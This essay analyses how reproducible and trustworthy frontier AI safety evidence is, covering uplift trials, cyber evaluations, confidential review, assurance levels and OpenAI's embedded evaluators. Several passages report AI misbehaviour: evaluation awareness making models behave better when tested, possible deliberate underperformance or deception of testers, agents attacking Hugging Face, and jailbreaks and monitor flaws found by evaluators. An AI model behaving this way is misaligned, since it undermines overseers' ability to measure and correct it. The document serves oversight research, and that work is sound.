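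Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was harmless. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

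The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. A developer that cited the trial as proof that these models gave no help would be overstating the result, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

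The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI (P = 0.059). Pooling all five tasks gave an estimated improvement of about 1.4-fold, but the interval included the possibility of no effect, and the team designed this analysis after seeing the data.

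Readers can check much of the study by Hong and colleagues. They registered the main outcome before participants began work, and the full analysis plan later, while the analysts still did not know who had used AI. They also published the analysis code and the program that assigned participants to groups, which took its random numbers from a public source at times fixed in advance.

Registration matters here because the team could have made a more striking result its headline. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Without registration, readers could not have ruled out that a team had seen the data and then chosen this result as its headline, or dropped it in favour of the reassuring one.

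Readers can also see what the team changed. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. This affects the main outcome, but they made the change before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour one side. The result under the original threshold would still be worth seeing. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers.

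The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. The team does not list participants' conversations with the models among the materials it released, though these would help outsiders judge whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or the novices failed to get it from them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

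Repeating the trial would require a suitable laboratory, about 150 volunteers and more than 22,000 hours of their time. It would probably need more people than that, because with a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, a trial needs about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Newer models superseded those in the trial before anyone could repeat it. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 when 12 of the 39 sessions were left and to Claude Opus 4.1 when five were left, so the "AI" in the trial was a changing mixture of models. By the time the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, six months after the last session, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

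Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. A second team could run the same design with current models, but a different result would not show that the first was wrong. The figures for the internet-only group should stay useful longer, since they measure how hard the tasks are for novices without AI.

### A simulated network attack

Long agent tasks need no volunteers, but each attempt is expensive, so testers make few of them. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer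 checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts give a very imprecise estimate. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the second. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in total). AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, those 84 attempts could use 8.4 billion tokens.

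Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. It solved AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one had never solved it. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. This seems right, but comparing three successes with six adds little support for it.

The average number of steps completed is more informative when there are only a few expensive attempts, because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Publishing the number of steps completed in each attempt would let others calculate the uncertainty of those averages.

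An outsider who tested "Claude Mythos Preview" and saw seven successes in ten attempts could not tell whether a difference from the published result came from chance or from testing another version. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused AISI's hacking data, state that the data came from the newer of two checkpoints, so readers can at least match the results to a version. To reproduce the results, an outsider would also need the simulated network, the software that lets the model act in it, and the checkpoint itself, which AISI obtained from Anthropic.

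Testers also have to restore the network to the same state before each attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that exploited the progress a different model had already made in the target system. Without a reset, the attempts are not independent, because an earlier one may help a later one succeed.

Even an exact repeat of the test would not show how dangerous the model is in practice, because AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

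When a long task is too expensive to repeat, outsiders may still be able to check the logs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes scoring whether an agent's logs are sufficient to reconstruct the decisions behind a safety result. Two evaluations may both report that an agent resisted an attack, even though one logged every tool call and permission and the other logged little more than the result.

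Solozobov scored four existing sets of records for completeness on twelve fields, with results from 0.458 to 0.833 out of 1. None of the records met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed circumstances, such as different permissions. This is a small demonstration by one author, who ran no new models and used records from only one real testing platform. A high score also wouldn't show that the logs were accurate or the safety claim true. But checking records for completeness addresses a real gap, because a transcript can't replace a repeat of the evaluation if it omits what the agent was allowed to do.

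### When a repeatable result misleads

Behavioural tests of alignment put a model in a situation where it could deceive, cheat or cause damage, and record what it does. If testers share the scenarios, other teams can rerun them almost as easily as a benchmark. The results may vary with wording and chance, but evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is a more serious problem because it can bias every repeat in the same direction.

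Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test scenarios as tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If it classifies only 10% of real situations as tests, the rate in actual use will be 4.5%, nine times higher. Repeating the same test only makes the 0.5% estimate more precise. A team that writes its own scenarios will get a similar figure if the model classifies those as tests just as often, so the result can be both reproduced and replicated and still be wrong about the model's behaviour in use.

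A single statement in a model's instructions can change whether it behaves as if it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) reports on a model trained to produce a particular marker when it treats a situation as a test. When a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation was added to the model's instructions, the marker fell close to zero on every dataset. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because testers can also evaluate a deployed model. Since the model was trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

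Ordinary models seem to distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six openly available models that would separate test questions from real users' messages. Given one test question and one real message, the best version of their measure identified the test question more than 70% of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50%. But in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 replies to questions from an honesty test, a grader saw no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The internal measure also predicted poorly which replies would show such awareness.

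Searching transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most of the awareness, if the internal pattern does represent awareness. The pattern may partly represent differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like messages from the public. Heidari and colleagues also measured whether models showed awareness in their replies, which is different from whether awareness made them behave better.

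Anthropic has tested the effect on behaviour more directly by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Results on other tests changed little. The model may be somewhat more willing to assist misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect real users.

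Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The evaluator was apparently Apollo Research, which received two early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. If Apollo had instead published a low rate of misbehaviour, other teams might have reproduced it and become more confident in a figure that Apollo did not trust.

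Awareness of being tested may make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that someone is testing its abilities from a belief that someone is testing its willingness to refuse, and reports that the first predicts compliance. A model might answer a harmful request because it takes the request for an exam question. The experiments used one model and the 55 prompts that provoked the most awareness, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary tests.

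Reporting how often a model recognised the test would help, but testers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8's outputs mentioned being evaluated more often than those of recent models, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. For now, a better check is to run each scenario with different cues about whether it is real and compare the results with records of actual use. The average score means little if behaviour changes with the cues.

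### Staff judgements

Developers rely more on their staff's judgement when a model outgrows the tests that used to show it was below a threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post, argues that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6. On one test of AI research skill, the model used an experimental set-up to make a program 427 times faster; the task's threshold was 100 times. The post says that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's autonomy then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. It also credits Anthropic with openly acknowledging that it had entered a "gray zone" where it could no longer easily rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

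Outsiders could ask 16 other experts the question put to the employees if they had its exact wording. But those experts would lack the employees' experience of working with the model, which is the main reason to ask employees. The employees also don't answer independently, since they use the same model, talk to one another and work for a company that wants to release it. Surveying more of them would not remove any bias they share.

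A developer could publish the individual answers without names, along with the evidence each person had seen. It could also give a second panel from outside the company a few weeks with the model. Better still, each employee could make a written prediction about whether the model could complete a particular week-long project, and the developer could then set the project and see who was right.

Judgements by comparison are harder to check because the earlier judgement they rely on has to be checked first. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model shows no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

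### The seven kinds compared

The order below runs roughly from the easiest to repeat to the hardest.

| Kind of evidence | What a repeat needs | What makes results vary | What can stand in for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Tasks, scoring code, model version, settings | Token budget, number of answers allowed, feedback | Results of every attempt, with the tokens used |
| Refusal test with a grader model | Prompts, tested model, grader and its instructions | Changes to either model, grader errors | Raw replies that a second team grades again |
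| Behavioural test of alignment | Scenarios, model version, software that runs them | Wording, chance, whether the model recognises the test | Runs with different cues, records of real use |
| Long agent task | The environment in its starting state, agent software, exact checkpoint, large budget | Few attempts, model version, leftovers from earlier attempts | Complete logs, steps reached in each attempt |
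| Expert red teaming | Similar experts with the same time, access and definition of success | Skill and ideas of the experts | An independent second team, with a count of shared findings |
| Trial of whether AI helps people do harm | Laboratory or other setting, hundreds of participants, the original models | Participants' skill, low success rates, new models during the trial | Preregistration, blinded assessment, published code and data |
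| Staff judgement about a threshold | Exact question, the same evidence, people with similar experience of the model | Shared bias, choice of people, pressure to release | Individual answers, an outside panel, predictions that someone later tests |

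## Review by outsiders when the method stays confidential

Raw replies, complete logs and the answers of an outside panel can substitute for replication only if someone outside the company sees them. Developers often have reasons not to publish this material, but they can show it in confidence to a few reviewers, who then report their conclusions publicly. Done well, such review provides assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves.

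### Reasons for withholding a method

An information hazard justifies withholding dangerous prompts, but not harmless details such as the number of attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies already withhold details of how attackers might use their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This practice seems right, but the hazard gives a developer little reason to refuse a reviewer who already knows how to make such weapons.

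The risk that test items will leak into training data justifies keeping most of them private, but only until the developer retires the test. The developer can then publish the old items unless they are hazardous. Outside testers also risk leaks, because running a private test through a company's service shows the company every question. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, who argue that effective outside evaluation requires privacy for both sides.

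Security is a reason to withhold details of filters and monitors, since an attacker who knows how they work can look for gaps. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Publishing these before OpenAI had fixed them would have been reckless. But people who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the vendor first and the public later, so security tends to justify delaying disclosure more than withholding details permanently.

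Trade secrecy differs from the other reasons for confidentiality because it protects the company rather than the public. It is still a legitimate interest, since a good elicitation technique may have cost a lot to develop and a rival could copy it for nothing. Companies also worry that evaluators who work on their premises will take what they learn to a competitor. They can reasonably ask reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements and to wait before joining a rival. Refusing review altogether is harder to defend because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems.

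A developer that redacts something should give the specific reason, because the reason affects how long the details need to stay secret. A recipe for a weapon may stay dangerous for decades, whereas a vulnerability matters only until someone fixes it. A reader who sees only "withheld for safety reasons" can't tell when, if ever, to expect the details.

### Why publishing more would not be enough

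Brundage and colleagues argue that even if a developer published everything it safely could, readers would still lack grounds for trusting its claims. Some of the most important details would remain confidential, and many of the published ones would need an expert to interpret them. Because the company would be reporting on itself, readers also couldn't know whether it had softened or left out unfavourable findings.

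Outsiders can't learn enough by testing the public product. Some systems never leave the company, and others have fewer safeguards and go only to selected customers. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time. Developers may publish less as criminals and governments misuse their models. When a product combines several models, its final output will reveal less about how it was produced. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately score badly.

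The argument shows that publication is not enough, but publication may still be necessary. Public details let other people check the reviewers, and they cost less than an audit. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if auditing became common, so their proposals for auditing should be examined carefully. The point about unfavourable findings holds regardless of who makes it.

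### A signed statement in the report

The simplest arrangement is an attestation, a signed statement by a third party that it has checked something others cannot see. Under STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, the developer decides which details would be dangerous to publish and leaves them out of its report. It gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party reads them and writes an attestation, which the developer includes in the report.

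McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to need confidential outside review. They also let a developer use it for any other detail if the developer reasonably believes that publishing the detail would be against the public interest. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can list every hazard in advance, but it lets the company decide first what to hide.

An attestation can be valuable because it can tell readers how demanding a test was. In the earlier example, a model passed a test that was equally likely to be strong or weak, and this raised a reader's belief in its safety from 50% to 68%. Suppose a reviewer always signs for a strong test and also signs for a share s of weak ones. A signed pass then raises belief to

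(0.475 + 0.475s) / (0.525 + 0.875s),

where 0.475 is the probability that a model is safe and passes (the same for either test), and 0.525 and 0.875 are the probabilities that a model passes the strong test and the weak one. If the reviewer never signs for a weak test, belief rises to 90%. It rises to 81% if the reviewer signs for one weak test in five, and to 74% if the reviewer signs for half of them. A reviewer who signs for everything leaves it at 68%.

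The wording of the reviewer's statement therefore matters. A reader learns nothing about the test's strength from "We have read the withheld prompts", which could be true of any test. "We judge these prompts hard enough to reveal a model that has the skill" is much more informative, provided the reviewer is competent to judge. Neither statement confirms that the developer ran the test as described, because the reviewer can't learn that from the prompts alone.

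### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim in a NeurIPS paper should depend on who has seen the evidence. Authors would list each safety claim, the material needed to evaluate it and the tier of disclosure they want. They would also state the model version they tested, the test environment, any filters or other components, and the remaining uncertainty.

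In the public tier, which is the default, authors release enough for others to rerun the test, including the prompts, code and scoring rules. The claim then carries the same weight as any ordinary published result.

The controlled tier is for material that would create a serious risk if published. A confidential panel or approved auditors review it, and the public gets a summary of the methods and results, a reason for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers examined. This review can support a strong but qualified claim.

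The restricted tier is for material that authors cannot show anyone, even in confidence. They have to explain why they cannot share it. Any claim based on the material can serve only as background, not as grounds for release. A paper whose main finding depends on such a claim would not be suitable for the conference as an empirical safety paper.

The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received money from the authors' organisation in the past two. They would read the material in a secure environment that logs access and forbids copies, then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. One suitable reviewer could replace the panel if the material had nothing to do with weapons, hacking, deception or thresholds for large-scale risk.

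Government institutes, independent evaluators and universities would host the reviews. The conference would pick the host so that authors couldn't choose a lenient one. The host would know who the authors were but remove their names before the panel saw the material, though the panel could probably guess whose work it was because so few companies build the most advanced models.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of work split among the panel, or 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to read a method and question it but not to rerun many tests. They also contradict themselves about who may serve. The main proposal admits only unaffiliated academics and staff of government institutes, but the detailed rules also admit researchers from organisations such as METR.

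An invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B shows how the tiers would work. The paper claims, from 2,400 private prompts, that the model stays below a threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction. The panel receives the prompts, the scores and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported within its scope, but lists what it calls minor gaps. The grader disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, the testers didn't let the model work as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model recognised the test. The paper also gives a refusal rate on a public test, which anyone can rerun, and reports 90 days of use without an escalating incident, which counts only as background.

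Those gaps don't look minor. An error rate of 8% would affect 192 of the 2,400 replies, which might be enough to move the model across the threshold. The simple prompting could also have understated the model's ability, which matters because the claim is that the ability is low. Readers can find all this in the panel's statement, but the paper would also carry the label "Confidentially Reviewed", and some will read only the label.

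### Objections to the tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues address the objection that the most important tests are too dangerous to release. They reply that only the public tier requires release, and that other fields already review sensitive material in confidence. For example, medical ethics boards read patients' data, and specialist teams examine software flaws before they are made public. This answers the objection for nearly all tests. For the rest, the restricted tier narrows the claim and doesn't require anyone to reveal the evidence.

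Companies might also ignore the conference, since they can publish on their own websites and still influence governments. The reply is that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that their own publications lack. This is only partly convincing, because most of the safety claims discussed so far appeared in system cards or launch announcements, which no conference reviews. The rule would not apply to those claims and would affect them mainly by setting an example.

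Strict rules might also drive companies away from peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies already combine public reports with redactions and private disclosure, and that failing to meet even the controlled tier would itself be informative. But if the company withdrew the paper and published it elsewhere, the public would never learn of the failure, because only the reviewers would have seen the original submission.

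Another objection is that repeating a test exactly has limited value when models behave differently in use than in tests. Authors would have to state the test conditions so readers could at least see what the evidence does and doesn't cover. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't claim this removes the uncertainty.

They take the risk of capture or leaks more seriously, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked with the companies. They propose fixed terms, recusal and access logs, which should help, although the logs can't show what someone who opened a file later told a colleague. They would also start with a pilot of at most five papers to limit the damage if the safeguards fail.

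### Four levels of assurance

How deeply an auditor can examine a model depends first on their access to it. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. If the model never gives a dangerous answer, the auditor may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. White-box access also covers the weights and the model's internal activity, so an auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing or look for signs that it recognises a test. Gray-box access covers some of the internals. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and Vishwarupe and colleagues also rely on this conclusion.

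Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access to the model with access to the company. The level describes how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor at a high level could conclude with great confidence that the safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
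|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system: black-box access to several versions with filters on or off, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring problem |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more: gray-box access to key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of release decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure in the cases examined |
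| AAL-3, high | Several years: white-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and most concealment would have come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | The claim holds even if the company tries hard to deceive |

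If a company claims that its model resists 99% of jailbreaks, an auditor at AAL-1 could try other jailbreaks and report how many worked. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the company arrived at 99%. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and could discover that the company had picked the most favourable ones. The auditor would also check that the tested model is the one customers use. AAL-2 is therefore needed to resolve most of the doubts that a missing method creates.

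Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and perhaps $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered neither level feasible yet, but thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon. AAL-4 relies partly on the cryptographic methods that the next section explains.

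An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise, a company that updates its model every few weeks could keep advertising an audit of a version it no longer sells.

### Outside testing before a release

Outside testers often get less time than is expected even at AAL-1. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects the dates. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

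When testing ends close to a release, outsiders may not have time to check the repairs. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't verify the final safeguards. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That was true of the repaired safeguards, but it slightly overstates the case for the model as a whole, because the institute's other tests still provided some evidence.

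The outside reviewers who receive private versions of Anthropic's risk reports can say whether a redaction hides something that weakens the conclusion, which readers of the redacted report on Claude Mythos Preview could not tell. But a private version is still Anthropic's own account of its evidence. Unless reviewers also get transcripts or access to the model, they can find a bad argument more easily than a false statement. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its reviews of companies' risk assessments separately from its own model evaluations, and readers should also keep the two separate.

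### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a sustained period and can see some of what its staff see. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that his company would give them "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried something similar when three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, at first for two days on site and eventually for six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. OpenAI also published its own report on the attack, but Redwood Research said that the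 outside team hadn't seen it beforehand and that confirming it was beyond their remit.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. It linked these agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Access and duration | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, code and monitoring records | OpenAI picks the staff they may speak to freely |
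| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including what internal tests missed | Intermediate versions, samples of behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment isn't settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models, tests, results and researchers | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
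| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are claims that a problem is absent, so their value depends on how likely Apollo's search is to find one if it exists. Apollo's access to training data should help, because outsiders testing a finished model can't see what its training rewarded.

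The terms restrict that search. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is important, but outsiders who haven't seen the withheld information will struggle to tell whether the company has kept it.

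The rules for conversations are stricter. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

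Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This reverses the usual roles in attestation, since the company has to vouch for what the outsider has found. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's statement that it may disclose a refusal to attest and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a good feature of the arrangement because it lets readers ask why OpenAI refused.

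Three safety researchers who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face review, said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They saw it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

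The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but the agreements go further than a week of black-box testing. Apollo's access to code, data and intermediate versions exceeds AAL-1, and four months is long enough for AAL-2. However, AAL-2 also requires an examination of the company as a whole, which the agreements lack. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come closer to a company-wide examination by including how test results inform decisions to release a model.

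### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

A reviewer who depends on the developer may sign too easily. Suppose a reviewer would approve one weak test in five, so that a signed pass raises belief in safety to 81%. If the developer can approach up to five such reviewers without disclosing it and publish the first signature it gets, a weak test will be approved 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5, if the reviewers judge independently). Belief should then rise only to 71%. The signature loses most of its value because the developer can choose among reviewers, even though each reviewer is as honest as before.

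Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. They would have someone other than the audited company pay at AAL-3 and above, but allow the company to pay at lower levels. Company payment is probably unavoidable at those levels for now, but readers need to know about it. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports almost never explain how the developer chose and paid its evaluators.

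A non-profit that takes no fee still depends on the company to invite it back. METR lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developer, and its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. The two kinds of report can usefully check each other, since evaluators get better access in a partnership but are freer to criticise without one.

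Goodfire is the least independent of OpenAI's four assessors on these criteria. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which thezvi compared to contract work. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the approach. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps debug a model isn't well placed to judge whether the fixes are good enough, so readers should treat its findings more like those of OpenAI's own staff.

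OpenAI has a large say over scope. It approves individual team members in many cases, according to Mother Jones (whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI), and it agreed different terms with each assessor. METR has the most freedom within its limits, since it can set its own priorities and decide how to investigate the chosen training run. But it can't choose a different run, so even excellent work could miss the worst behaviour if that occurred elsewhere.

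Reviewers' rights to publish have varied between engagements. For their study of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had. In the Hugging Face review, the team could at least state that OpenAI had redacted important information and that the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe it. The team also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. Apollo's terms are better still, because it may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

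A reviewer's ability to disclose redactions is valuable because it reduces the company's incentive to make them. A company that can remove a damaging passage without trace gains from doing so. But if the reviewer can write "OpenAI removed evidence that bears on this conclusion", readers will assume that the evidence was bad. Grossman described the same unravelling for sellers.

OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments include sections on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Brundage and colleagues or Vishwarupe and colleagues had asked for each of these in some form. How well these provisions work won't be clear until there is a serious disagreement over a redaction.

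### Whether companies act on the findings

Outside review can make a model safer only if the company responds to what the reviewers find, and there is some evidence that companies do. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Casper and three co-authors, is a much broader study with less encouraging results. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and other organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the team classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own policies. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met its criteria for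 significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

The true share of serious findings that got no response is probably lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. The study counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model or adding a safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without saying who had found the problem, would be counted as having done nothing. Some findings may also have been wrong or already out of date.

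Governments seldom made up for the lack of a public response. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

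Even when a company responds to reviewers' findings, its fixes often go unverified. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards, but both reported that they had not verified the fixes. A return visit of a few days might have been enough to check.

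## Technical proof that a stated test was run

Readers of a confidential review have to trust the reviewer. For a few kinds of statement, a developer can instead offer evidence that anyone can check. It can show, for example, that it fixed its test items before a certain date or that a particular model produced a particular score. The techniques come from cryptography and secure hardware and can keep both the model and the test items secret.

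*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose first author was Miles Brundage, is the report with ten remedies that OpenAI introduced. It examines how far developers make claims that others can verify, and cautions that making such claims is only part of trustworthy AI development. That caution applies here because a developer can prove exactly what happened in a test even if the test was a poor one.

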